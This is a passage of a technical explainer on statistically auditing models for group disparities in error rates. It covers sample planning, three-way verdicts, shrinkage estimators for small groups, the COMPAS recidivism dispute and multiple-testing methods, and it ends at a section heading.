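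Developers must also keep all of a person's records in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise the model can learn details specific to people who reappear in the test data, and its error rates will look lower than they would be for new patients, a bias that confidence intervals don't correct.

### Planning a sample

An auditor who can choose the size of the test set should start from the precision needed in each group. Rearranging Wald's formula gives a rough answer, where p is the expected rate and h is the half-width:

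n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, a group needs 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 139 positive cases. Anglin gives 138 to 145, depending on the interval method. If 5% of the group have the condition, about 2,780 members are needed to include 139 positive cases. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, a random sample would need about 55,600 people to include that many of its members. It is usually cheaper to sample more heavily from the small group or to seek out its positive cases.

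Estimating the same sensitivity to within 2.5 points takes 547 to 562 positives, about four times as many. If the model performs worse than expected, the audit will be less precise than planned, because estimates of rates nearer 50% vary more. With 139 positives, a true sensitivity of 80% gives a half-width of nearly 7 points. Estimates of the gap between two groups are less precise than estimates for one group. For two groups with 139 positives each, the half-width for the gap is about 7 points even if both sensitivities are 90%.

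For their chest X-ray test set, Sutariya and Petersen aimed for 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of the five largest racial groups. This ensures that every group has some positives, whereas a random sample of the same size might leave some groups with none. But an estimate from 35 images is still imprecise. If a model caught 28 of them, Wilson's interval for its sensitivity would run from 64% to 90%.

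### From an interval to a verdict

An auditor can reach a verdict from an interval for the gap only after deciding how large a gap matters. The auditor has to set this tolerance margin before seeing the results, since anyone who sees them first can choose a margin that produces the preferred answer. Suppose a hospital decides that false negative rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points. The table applies Newcombe's interval to five possible audits.

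| First group: missed | Second group: missed | Gap in points (95% interval) | Statistically significant? | Verdict at a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 | 2 (−1.4 to 5.4) | No | Gap shown to be small |
| 1,900 of 10,000 | 1,700 of 10,000 | 2 (0.9 to 3.1) | Yes | Gap shown to be small |
| 350 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 | 18 (14.2 to 21.7) | Yes | Gap shown to be large |
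| 30 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 13 (1.2 to 24.4) | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 6 of 20 | 170 of 1,000 | 13 (−2.6 to 35.0) | No | Inconclusive |

The audit shows that a gap is small if the whole interval lies within the margin, and large if the whole interval lies beyond it. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a gap. The gap in the second row is significant but trivial. The gap in the last row could be as large as 35 points, even though it is not significant.

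In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) propose this three-way rule for insurance regulators, with the verdicts Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. They borrow it from drug regulation, where a company must show that its generic medicine behaves like the original to within a set margin, and failing to find a difference is not enough. Their method uses a 90% interval, which limits to 5% the chance of passing a model whose true gap is at or beyond the margin. Their margins are a 5% difference in price, from a draft Colorado regulation, and a ratio of 0.80 between groups, a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law.

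An audit's verdict can depend on how the interval is computed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits of whether updating a model had narrowed the gap in sensitivity between two groups. Because they knew the true answer, they could count wrong verdicts. Across 2,000 audits with a margin of half a percentage point, the percentile bootstrap gave 78 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones, and the rest were inconclusive. The basic bootstrap, which reflects the percentile interval around the estimate and so has the same width, gave 376 correct verdicts but 43 wrong ones, 13 of which declared a reduction that had not happened. An auditor who chose the basic bootstrap because it reached a verdict more often would therefore have made about 14 times as many mistakes. Its coverage was 84.6%, against 92.2% for the percentile bootstrap.

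Part of the trouble was that Ceross and Zhu compared absolute gaps, which don't show which group did worse. When two groups have the same true rate, chance makes the measured gap sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and these errors cancel out on average unless the gaps are converted to absolute values. If a model misses 10% of positives in each of two groups with 20 positives each, the average absolute gap is about 7 percentage points even though the true gap is zero. Auditors can avoid this bias by reporting which group has the higher rate and computing the interval for the signed difference.

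### Who bears the burden of proof

Auditors disagree about what to do when the result is inconclusive. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group.

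This choice affects whether a model passes when a group is small. Suppose a regulator requires a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group and uses the one-sided limits from Himmelreich and colleagues, which lie 1.64 standard errors above or below the measured rate. The optimist rejects a model only if its upper limit is below 85%. A model with a measured sensitivity of 70% therefore passes if the group has 20 positives, because its upper limit is 87%, but fails with 200, when the limit is 75%. A developer with a bad model has a reason to test it on fewer people. The pessimist accepts a model only if its lower limit is at least 85%. A model with a measured sensitivity of 90% fails with 20 positives, because its lower limit is 79%, but passes with 200, when the limit is 86%. This rule gives a developer with a good model a reason to collect more data.

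*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as violating parity only if a group's rate of favourable decisions differs significantly from everyone else's. This protects developers from accusations based on a handful of cases. But if a system turns down 90% of people overall, the test cannot find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the system rejects all of them. The paper presents this as a limit on what data can reveal, and its charts would let an auditor see in advance which groups are too small to test. Someone could still mistake "no significant violation" for evidence that the system is fair.

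Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness metric should never make a model look worse just because someone collected more data on a group. They criticise a proposal by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's performance gap by the group's share of the data. A gap of 70 points counts as 0.7 if the group makes up 1% of the data, but as 14 if the group makes up 20%. A developer could therefore make the model look fairer by leaving the group out. The rule also sets a lower standard for small groups, which often include the groups that have suffered most from discrimination.

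They tested their own two metrics on 18 public datasets by training models on increasing shares of the data from the worst-performing group. Both metrics tended to rise as the share grew, including the optimist's, which they had expected might discourage data collection. But the extra data went into training, so the models were improving. A developer who audits a finished model gets no such benefit from a larger test set and so still has an incentive to keep the test set small. The experiment also used Wald's formula on very small groups, which gave one group of a single person a lower accuracy limit of −11%.

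Placing the burden on the developer risks falsely declaring a violation, which can be expensive for regulators and organisations, as Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) point out in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. To certify a violation, they presume that the gap is within tolerance and require the lower confidence limit to exceed the margin. To screen for early warnings, they use a more sensitive test that accepts more false alarms near the margin, because missing a real problem may be worse than an extra investigation.

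These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different decisions. Huang and Hooker ask whether a firm has shown that its system complies, while Tang and colleagues' certification test checks whether an auditor has shown that it does not. It is reasonable to require strong evidence of a large gap before fining someone, and strong evidence of a small gap before declaring a model safe for a group. The developer or agency usually controls the data, so it should have to collect more when the result is inconclusive. Reporting all three outcomes makes this possible, whereas a pass-or-fail rule has to count every inconclusive result as a pass or a fail.

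The pessimist's rule can still require more data than exist. If a model misses 10% of positives in each of two groups, each group needs about 155 positives to have an 80% chance of passing at a 10-point margin, and about 620 at a 5-point margin. For a group like the six Hispanic women over 80 in Herlihy and colleagues' paper, a hospital could wait years to see 155 readmissions, and withholding a useful model until then could harm the same patients. The remaining option is to estimate the group's error rate partly from the results for similar groups, but this can hide the difference the audit was meant to find.

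## Experiments with known true rates: estimating error for very small groups

An audit of a real system gives one estimate per group, and nobody knows the true rate, so the audit can't show whether its method works for small groups. Researchers therefore test methods on data where they know the true rates. Some simulate patients and set the rates themselves. Others treat a very large dataset as the whole population, draw small test sets from it, and count how often each method's intervals contain the rates in the full data.

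*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) uses chosen failure rates to calculate how many cases an audit needs to assess a small group separately. In its example, a system fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of all cases, and in 2% of the rest, against a limit of 5%. The system passes an overall audit of 400 cases 85% of the time, and one of 1,600 cases almost every time, because its overall failure rate is only 2.1%. To have an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable group of that size, an auditor would need a random sample of 31,200 cases, of which 312 would come from the group. The 400-case audit could not show that even a group ten times larger meets the limit. With no failures among that group's roughly 40 cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 7%.

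### Shrinkage step by step

Suppose a model misses 20% of positives overall, and the groups' true false negative rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In one group with 20 positives, the model misses 8, or 40%. The Wilson interval based on this group alone is 22% to 61%. But a true rate of 40% would be four standard deviations above the average, so much of the excess is probably sampling error.

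Shrinkage moves the group's estimate towards the average. In the empirical Bayes version, the distance depends on how noisy the group's own rate is:

estimate = μ + w × (measured rate − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here μ is the average rate, τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups, and σ² is the sampling variance of this group's measured rate. The calculation for the example is as follows:

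1. The sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8/20 = 0.008. It uses the overall rate of 20% because the group's own rate is too noisy.
2. The variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025.
3. The weight on the group's own result is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.008) = 0.24.
4. The estimate is 20% + 0.24 × 20 points, or about 25%.

The standard deviation of this estimate is √(w × σ²), or 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of 16% to 33%. If the assumptions hold, the typical error for groups of this size falls from 8.9 points with separate estimates to 4.4 points with shrinkage.

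The result depends heavily on τ. The table shows the estimate for a group with a measured rate of 40% when the average is 20%.

| Positives in the group | τ = 2 points | τ = 5 points | τ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 20 | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| 200 | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The method is "empirical" because the auditor estimates μ and τ from the audit data. To estimate τ, the auditor measures how much the groups' rates differ, subtracts the variation that sampling error alone would produce, and attributes the rest to real differences. If the rates differ by less than sampling error would predict, the estimate of τ is zero and every group's estimated rate is the overall average.

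The James-Stein method, which dates from 1961, moves every group the same proportion of the way towards the average. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues use for 32 groups, it multiplies each group's distance from the average by

1 − 29 × s²/D

where s² is the variance of a single record, and D is the sum over all groups of group size times squared distance from the average. If the groups did not really differ, D would be about 31 × s², so the multiplier would be about 0.06 and the measured differences would almost vanish. If D were twice as large, the multiplier would be 0.53. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, point out that larger groups ought to move less, since their own rates are more reliable.

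### The diabetes experiment

Herlihy and colleagues tested these methods on records of diabetes patients admitted to 130 American hospitals between 1998 and 2008. They fitted a readmission model to a quarter of the data and treated the other 73,988 admissions as the whole population. The model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions, keeping the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender in the same proportions as in the population. A quarter of the groups had fewer than 10 members in a test set.

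Their own method, structured regression, predicts a group's error rate from a description of the group. The description includes an indicator for each race, age band and gender, and one for each of the 32 combinations. It also includes seven other facts, such as the group's average number of hospital visits in the previous year and the share of its members who were readmitted. The regression chooses its coefficients to minimise

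Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)²/σ² + λ × Σ |coefficient|

The first sum runs over the groups and gives more weight to those with less sampling error. The second is a lasso penalty, which penalises large coefficients and sets many coefficients to zero. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw on the results for Hispanic patients, for women and for the over-80s, and the group gets its own adjustment only if its data justify one. The method reproduces the separate estimates when λ is zero and gives every group the same rate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, fitting the regression on part of the test set and checking it on the rest.

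They also tested model-based metrics, a Bayesian method that Miller and colleagues proposed in 2021. The method models how the risk scores vary with patients' characteristics and outcomes, then calculates every error rate from the modelled scores.

| Method | Accuracy of estimates for small groups | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | Poor | Coverage close to 95% |
| James-Stein | Much better | Not tested |
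| Empirical Bayes | Much better | Not tested |
| Structured regression | Much better, and usually the best | Coverage close to 95%, up to 20% narrower |
| Model-based metrics | Worse than the three shrinkage methods | Narrowest, but coverage well below 95% |

Making an interval 20% narrower by collecting more data would take about 56% more records, so structured regression is useful, but the interval for a group of six is still wide. The separate estimates reached good coverage only because Herlihy and colleagues pooled information about variance across groups. When they estimated each group's variance from its own data, or used the bootstrap, coverage was well below the target level, as it is for Wald intervals in small samples.

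The experiment is a limited test of very small groups. Herlihy and colleagues averaged coverage over all 32 groups, so a method could look accurate even if its intervals often missed the true rate for a few of them. The "true" rates for the smallest groups are also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. If 6 of 5,000 sampled admissions were Hispanic women over 80, the full data contain only about 90 such admissions, and fewer that ended in readmission. The test sets were also random draws of admissions, so they did not reproduce the problem of one patient supplying many records to a hospital's audit.

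The results for the false negative rate, which matters most for follow-up care, were inconclusive. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether adding race, age and gender to the regression improved its fit. It did for the false positive rate, accuracy and the share of patients flagged, even after accounting for clinical differences, but not for the false negative rate (P = 0.47). The intervals for that rate were wide and mostly overlapped even after shrinkage, so they concluded that the samples were too small, rather than that the model served all groups equally. Shrinkage makes the groups' estimates nearly identical when the data show little evidence of differences, so a reader could easily mistake similar estimates for evidence of equal performance.

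*SureMap*, by two of the same researchers and their co-authors, treats a group's error rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute and an effect for their combination. On a version of the diabetes data, this gave more accurate estimates than structured regression, with the largest gains for small groups. The method can also use results from other organisations that have bought the same model. Khodak and colleagues fitted an income model to Californian census data and audited it in 50 other states and territories. With small samples, adding summary figures from the other places roughly halved the typical error and improved the estimates in all but two places. Hospitals that use the same model could therefore improve their estimates by sharing group counts and error rates, without sharing patient records. But the experiment left out groups with fewer than 40 records in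 the full data, so it provides little evidence about the rarest groups. It also measured only the accuracy of the estimates, not the coverage of any intervals.

### When a group is too small to test

Ferrara and colleagues keep each group's estimate separate and choose the test according to the amount of data. To compare a group's rate of favourable decisions with everyone else's, they count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian method called the Dirichlet-multinomial. It adds one to each count as a prior, draws many sets of probabilities consistent with the results, computes the gap between the two rates for each draw, and takes the middle 95% of those gaps as the interval. The audit reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

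One group in Ferrara and colleagues' census data had only two members in the test set. The Wald interval for its gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too precise for two people, and the bootstrap gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval with a neutral prior was −19 to +49 points. With a prior taken from the training data, it became −24 to +1, so the result depended largely on the prior. For a group of 210, the choice of method and prior made almost no difference. Because the true gaps in these real data are unknown, the comparisons show how much the methods' results differ but not how often each method's interval contains the true gap.

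The smallest group in which the test can detect a disparity depends on how common unfavourable decisions are. A system that refused 90% of people regardless of group would refuse all 35 members of a group about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is roughly the threshold for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The limit at that refusal rate is therefore 35 people, and it is lower when refusals are rarer. In a group of 10, the result is significant only with at least 6 refusals if the overall rate is 30%, 8 if it is 40%, and 9 if it is 50%.

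Ferrara and colleagues show that the approach also works for sensitivity if the auditor counts only positives. By the same arithmetic, if a model misses 40% of positives overall, the test detects a disparity in a group with 10 positives only when the model misses at least 8 of them.

Roy and colleagues use a small synthetic example to show how an audit can miss gaps in error rates without any warning. They simulated patients with 16 diseases. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any disease. With about 30 positives in the smallest age group, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. They recommend reporting the smallest group's number of positives and the minimum detectable gap beside each result.

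Another experiment used a deliberately biased model and gave the wrong data columns to the part of the audit that looks for causes. It reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs, and the output looked the same as a genuine clean result. These figures depend on how the simulated data was designed, so they don't show how often real audits fail.

### Borrowing records from outside the test set

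Another approach uses patients for whom the hospital has medical records but no risk scores. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, developed it for a model that an American health system used during the COVID-19 pandemic to help decide which patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. Because a transfer might prevent a bad outcome, they define the false negative rate using the patients who would have had a bad outcome if they had not been transferred.

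They rewrite a group's rate as the overall rate multiplied by a ratio:

group rate = overall rate × (group's share of missed cases)/(group's share of all cases)

If a group accounts for 3% of missed cases but 2% of all cases, the model misses cases in that group 1.5 times as often as average. Regression models estimate both shares from everyone's medical data, so the calculation does not rely only on the group's few missed patients. Outside records can help with one part of the calculation, estimating how likely a patient with given medical characteristics is to belong to each group. The method gives these records less weight if they predict group membership poorly in the test data.

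In simulations, Wastvedt and colleagues took the true rates from a separate set of 50,000 artificial patients. With test sets of 100 to 2,000 patients, the new estimates varied much less than those from their earlier method, which sometimes could not produce an estimate. Most of the gain came from rewriting the formula, and the outside records added little in the main simulations.

The real audit covered 3,649 patients, with 8,449 more as outside data. The method gave the outside records a weight of only 0.004, so it used almost no information from them. It still made the estimate for Black patients considerably more precise, although the model had missed only 11 of them. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the test data, the earlier method had estimated a miss rate of 100% with no interval. The new estimate was more plausible, but its interval ran from 0%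 to 100%. Such an estimate is of little use to hospitals, except to make clear that they do not know how well the model serves these patients.

The method also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded medical data, race and ethnicity add no information about risk. That could be wrong if the records describe some groups' illnesses less completely. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates held up in simulations that violated this assumption, but a hospital can't easily check how much its own records violate it.

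### When shrinkage hides a group that is worse off

The main objection to shrinkage is that it works badly for a group whose true rate is far from the average. Suppose the true miss rate in the group with 20 positives is 40%, but the auditor still assumes an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The shrunken estimate will then average 25%, and its 95% interval will contain the true rate in fewer than 1 in 100 test sets. The interval would contain a true rate of 30% in 58% of test sets, and a true rate of 20% in almost all of them. Coverage can average 95% across all groups but be poor for the badly served groups that the audit is meant to find.

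Better interval formulas solve only part of this problem. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) had already proposed intervals for empirical Bayes estimates in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, though Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard ones. The usual intervals can have low coverage when the true rates do not follow a normal distribution. The robust intervals guarantee 95% coverage whatever the distribution, but only on average across groups. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) tested intervals of this kind on subgroups of a medical trial, using the full trial's results as the truth. The intervals were 15% to 50% shorter than usual and kept average coverage at 95%, but the paper warns that coverage for particular subgroups can be lower.

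Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, made this mistake with hospital death rates. Its Hospital Compare website published an estimated death rate after a heart attack for each hospital. Many hospitals treated few such patients, so its statistical model moved their rates towards the national average. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals. The website's method made small hospitals look about average, although their patients died more often even after adjustment for how ill they were. Each small hospital had too few patients to show that its own estimate was wrong, but their combined data clearly showed that the estimates were too low overall. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) had already pointed out that this kind of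 model assumes death rates do not depend on how many patients a hospital treats.

George and colleagues still used shrinkage, but they moved each hospital's rate towards the rate for hospitals with similar numbers of patients. The new model predicted deaths in later data much better. They also recommend adding up the predictions for small units and comparing the total with what happened. Suppose a model misses 8 of 20 positives in each of ten small groups. With the average and standard deviation from the earlier example, shrinkage gives an estimated miss rate of 25% for every group. But the model missed 80 of the 200 positives overall, or 40%, and the interval for that combined rate is 33% to 47%, so the estimates must be wrong for the groups as a whole.

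This check can't protect a group that differs from all the others. Structured regression offers some protection because it includes a term for each combination of attributes, so its estimates approach the true rates as the data grow, but that term has little effect when there are few data. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that shrinkage biases results towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. They say it is extremely important to examine intervals as well as estimates.

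Separate estimates cause the opposite problem. Suppose an audit covers 32 groups with 20 positives each, and the true miss rate is 20% in every group. There is about a 65% chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 40% or more. An auditor who investigated the group with the worst separate estimate would often be investigating a difference due to chance.

It therefore makes sense to publish both estimates, with the number of positives. The shrunken estimate is usually the better guess at a group's rate, while the separate interval shows which rates the group's own data rule out. For the group with 8 misses out of 20, the shrunken interval of 16% to 33% includes the overall rate of 20%, but the separate interval of 22% to 61% does not, so publishing only the shrunken interval would hide a warning sign. With 32 groups, such a warning could still be chance, so the next step is to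 collect more cases from that group. If the model still missed 40% with 200 positives, even the shrunken estimate would be 35%, with an interval of 30% to 40%.

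## Court records: the COMPAS risk score by race and across 58 subgroups

COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was the subject of the best-known dispute over group error rates. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe (later equivant), denied this. Both sides had calculated their figures correctly from the same records, and sampling error hardly affected the results because the groups numbered in the thousands.

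### The records and the error rates

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored when deciding whether to release them before trial. Its reporters then matched the scores by name and date of birth to about 80,000 local criminal records. They counted a defendant as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates.

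COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as a flag, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in them than in low scores. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black, not flagged | Black, flagged | White, not flagged | White, flagged |
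|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The next table gives the rates that follow from these counts, with intervals for the gaps by Newcombe's method.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | −3.2 (−5.6 to −0.7) |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 (18.2 to 24.5) |
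| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 (−23.5 to −16.0) |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 (0.0 to 7.7) |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 (9.5 to 14.6) |

COMPAS's accuracy differs by only three points between Black and white defendants, but its mistakes are of different kinds. Among people who were not rearrested, it had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among people who were rearrested, it had failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Both gaps are far too large for sampling error to explain, and a stricter cut-off does not remove them. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

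In its original article, ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted recidivism" for 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants. These figures are PPVs, which readers can easily mistake for accuracy. Accuracy was higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

COMPAS's separate score for violent crime shows the same pattern, although the outcome is much rarer. Its false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38% and 63%, respectively. Only about one in five of the people it flagged was rearrested for a violent offence. The score was 70% accurate, while a rule that flagged nobody would have been 89% accurate.

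### The developer's reply

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company's main argument was that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, meaning that PPV is the same in each group. A judge who sees a flag can then read it in the same way whatever the defendant's race. The company also pointed to the ranking of defendants within each group, and here ProPublica's own analysis agreed with it. Given two defendants of the same race, the score ranked their risk correctly about 62% of the time for both races.

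ProPublica replied that things look very different "from the perspective of the defendants", particularly those the score wrongly classed as future criminals. Judges can use PPV to see how often a flag is right, but the false positive rate matters more to defendants who will not reoffend.

The PPVs are similar, but the data do not show that they are equal. The interval for the gap runs from zero to almost eight points, where a positive gap means that flags were right more often for Black defendants. This does not support the idea that a flag was weaker evidence against them.

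### Why both sides' figures could be right

The two findings are linked by arithmetic, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. The link takes three steps:

1. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number whom the model correctly flags is N × p × (1 − FNR).
2. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the number of right flags by this ratio gives the number of false positives.
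3. Dividing the false positives by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

The result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For white defendants, the false positive rate is 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23.5%, as in the table. If Black defendants had the same PPV and false negative rate, their higher base rate would change the first term from 0.649 to 1.059, and their false positive rate would be 38%. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

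Chouldechova credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a related result. When base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot both give the two groups' recidivists the same average score and give their non-recidivists the same average score. Perfect prediction is again an exception. The same conflict appears in the earlier example of two patient groups whose risks were predicted correctly but whose false negative rates were very different.

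Under the identity, there are three ways to bring the Black defendants' figures closer to the white defendants' figures of 23%, 48% and 59%, each matching two of the figures but not the third.

| Black defendants | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Match PPV and false positive rate | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Match PPV and false negative rate | 38% | 48% | 59% |
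| Match both error rates | 23% | 48% | 70% |

The first option would miss two-thirds of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested. Chouldechova considers the first two options generally undesirable, because they reduce the disparity among people with one outcome but may increase it among people with the other. The third may be preferable in some cases, and a court could approach it by using a different cut-off for each group. But a flag would then no longer indicate the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Seven in ten flagged Black defendants would be rearrested, compared with six in ten flagged white defendants.

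### Choosing a measure

The consequences of a flag are the best guide to which error rate an audit should put first. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty in a range and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who are not rearrested, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the width of the range multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the range were 12 months wide, the Broward figures would give these Black defendants an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. Among defendants who are rearrested, the gap in false negative rates would give Black defendants an average of 2.4 months more.

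Where a flag leads to detention or a longer sentence, the false positive rate therefore measures the harm to people who would not have reoffended. Where courts use risk scores to choose people for support programmes, as some do, the false negative rate matters more, as in the hospital example. The audit should include PPV in both cases because it shows how reliable a flag is. But a regulator cannot require all three measures to be equal across groups when base rates differ, and a rule that requires only that the model "must be fair" does not specify which measure may differ.

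The identity also implies that when base rates differ and PPVs are equal, any score that sometimes flags people wrongly must have a gap in its false positive rates, its false negative rates or both. A gap alone is therefore not evidence of a fault in the way COMPAS was built. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were about 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the ratio was 1.72, and the published standard error implies a 95% interval of 1.46 to 2.05. These four factors therefore account for part of the disparity but not all of it. The remaining disparity does not by itself establish bias, because rearrest rates may still differ between Black and white defendants who match on all four.

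### From two groups to 58

A comparison by race can hide differences within each race, but finding them requires testing many groups, which makes false alarms likely. If an auditor tests 58 groups at the 5% level and the model treats them all alike, an average of 2.9 groups will still show a statistically significant disparity. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁸, or about 95%. Real subgroups overlap (women under 25 are also women), which changes this probability but not the average.

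The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 58 groups is then tested at the 0.09% level, and its interval uses a multiplier of 3.33 instead of 1.96. This makes the intervals 70% wider, and returning them to their original width would take almost three times as much data. The correction also ignores overlap between groups, so it is often stricter than necessary.

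Many audits skip these tests and report only the largest gap, which is biased upwards. Suppose 58 separate groups each have 50 people who were not rearrested, and the true false positive rate is 30% in every group. The highest measured rate will typically be about 45%, which is 15 points above the average even though the groups' true rates are the same. With 500 such people in each group, the spurious gap would be about 5 points. The bias arises because selecting the largest gap favours groups whose measured rates are inflated by chance, and chance variation is larger in small groups.

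*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of group disparity share this defect. It warns that developers could therefore try to fix a model that already performs equally well for everyone. Dropping small groups reduces the bias, but the audit then omits people who may already be marginalised. Slides from a related talk, in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), say the bias affects the average gap, the largest gap and the variance between groups. They add that it makes comparisons between different groupings unfair. A model audited across 58 subgroups will usually appear to have a larger maximum gap than the same model audited by race alone.

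A simple correction to the variance subtracts the part that sampling error would produce, as shrinkage does. It gives a better measure of the overall spread but does not identify which groups the model serves badly.

### Limits that hold for every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) offers one method for certifying that a model performs adequately for particular groups and another for flagging groups where it does not. Both methods need only the model's predictions and the outcomes for a test set. They define a group's disparity as its rate minus a target, such as the rate for the whole population.

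Certification uses confidence limits that are simultaneously valid, so that a 90% guarantee covers the whole set of limits and not each one separately. The auditor computes lower limits as follows:

1. Measure every group's disparity in the test set.
2. Draw several hundred bootstrap samples from the whole test set and recompute every group's disparity in each one.
3. In each sample, find how far each group's new disparity lies above its measured one, and divide by a scale close to that group's standard error. Keep only the largest result across all the groups.
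4. Find the value t that 90% of these largest results do not exceed.
5. Set each group's lower limit at its measured disparity minus t times its scale.

If the largest overestimate is within t, all the others are too, so every limit holds. The method measures all the groups on the same bootstrap samples, so unlike Bonferroni, it accounts for the overlap between them. Upper limits work the same way.

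Without the scale in step 3, the smallest and noisiest groups would determine t, and every group would get the same very large correction. A standard error estimated from a tiny group is unreliable, so Cherian and Candès recommend basing the scale on the variance in the whole test set. They also stop the scale from shrinking further for groups below a chosen share of the data, which was 1% in their experiments. These groups get wider limits as a result. With this scale, a small group with no errors still gets an interval with some width, whereas its Wald interval would have zero width.

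The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations with known true values, limits meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 81% to 87% of trials with 400 records or fewer, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. Certification also takes a lot of data. In one of these simulations, the scaled method certified 15% of the groups that truly met the standard with 100 records, and 74% with 1,600.

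### Flagging groups with few false discoveries

Wrongly certifying a model as adequate for a group can leave the group's members exposed to harm, while wrongly flagging a group mostly leads to an unnecessary investigation. Cherian and Candès therefore use a weaker guarantee for flagging, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that were wrongly flagged.

The auditor computes a P value for each group, testing whether its disparity exceeds a tolerance margin, and sorts the P values from smallest to largest. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then compares each with a threshold that rises along the list. With 58 groups and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the threshold is 0.1/58, or 0.0017, for the smallest P value, 0.0034 for the second and 0.017 for the tenth. The auditor finds the last P value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every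 group before it. If ten groups are flagged, about one may be a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction would apply the 0.0017 threshold to every group.

Cherian and Candès tested the procedure on Californian census records, auditing a model that predicted income across 89 groups defined by age, race and sex. They treated the full held-out data as the truth and ran 1,000 audits at each of six sample sizes. The false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, against a limit of 10%. It was low because few groups had a true disparity exactly at the margin, where false alarms are most likely.

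### The audit of the COMPAS subgroups

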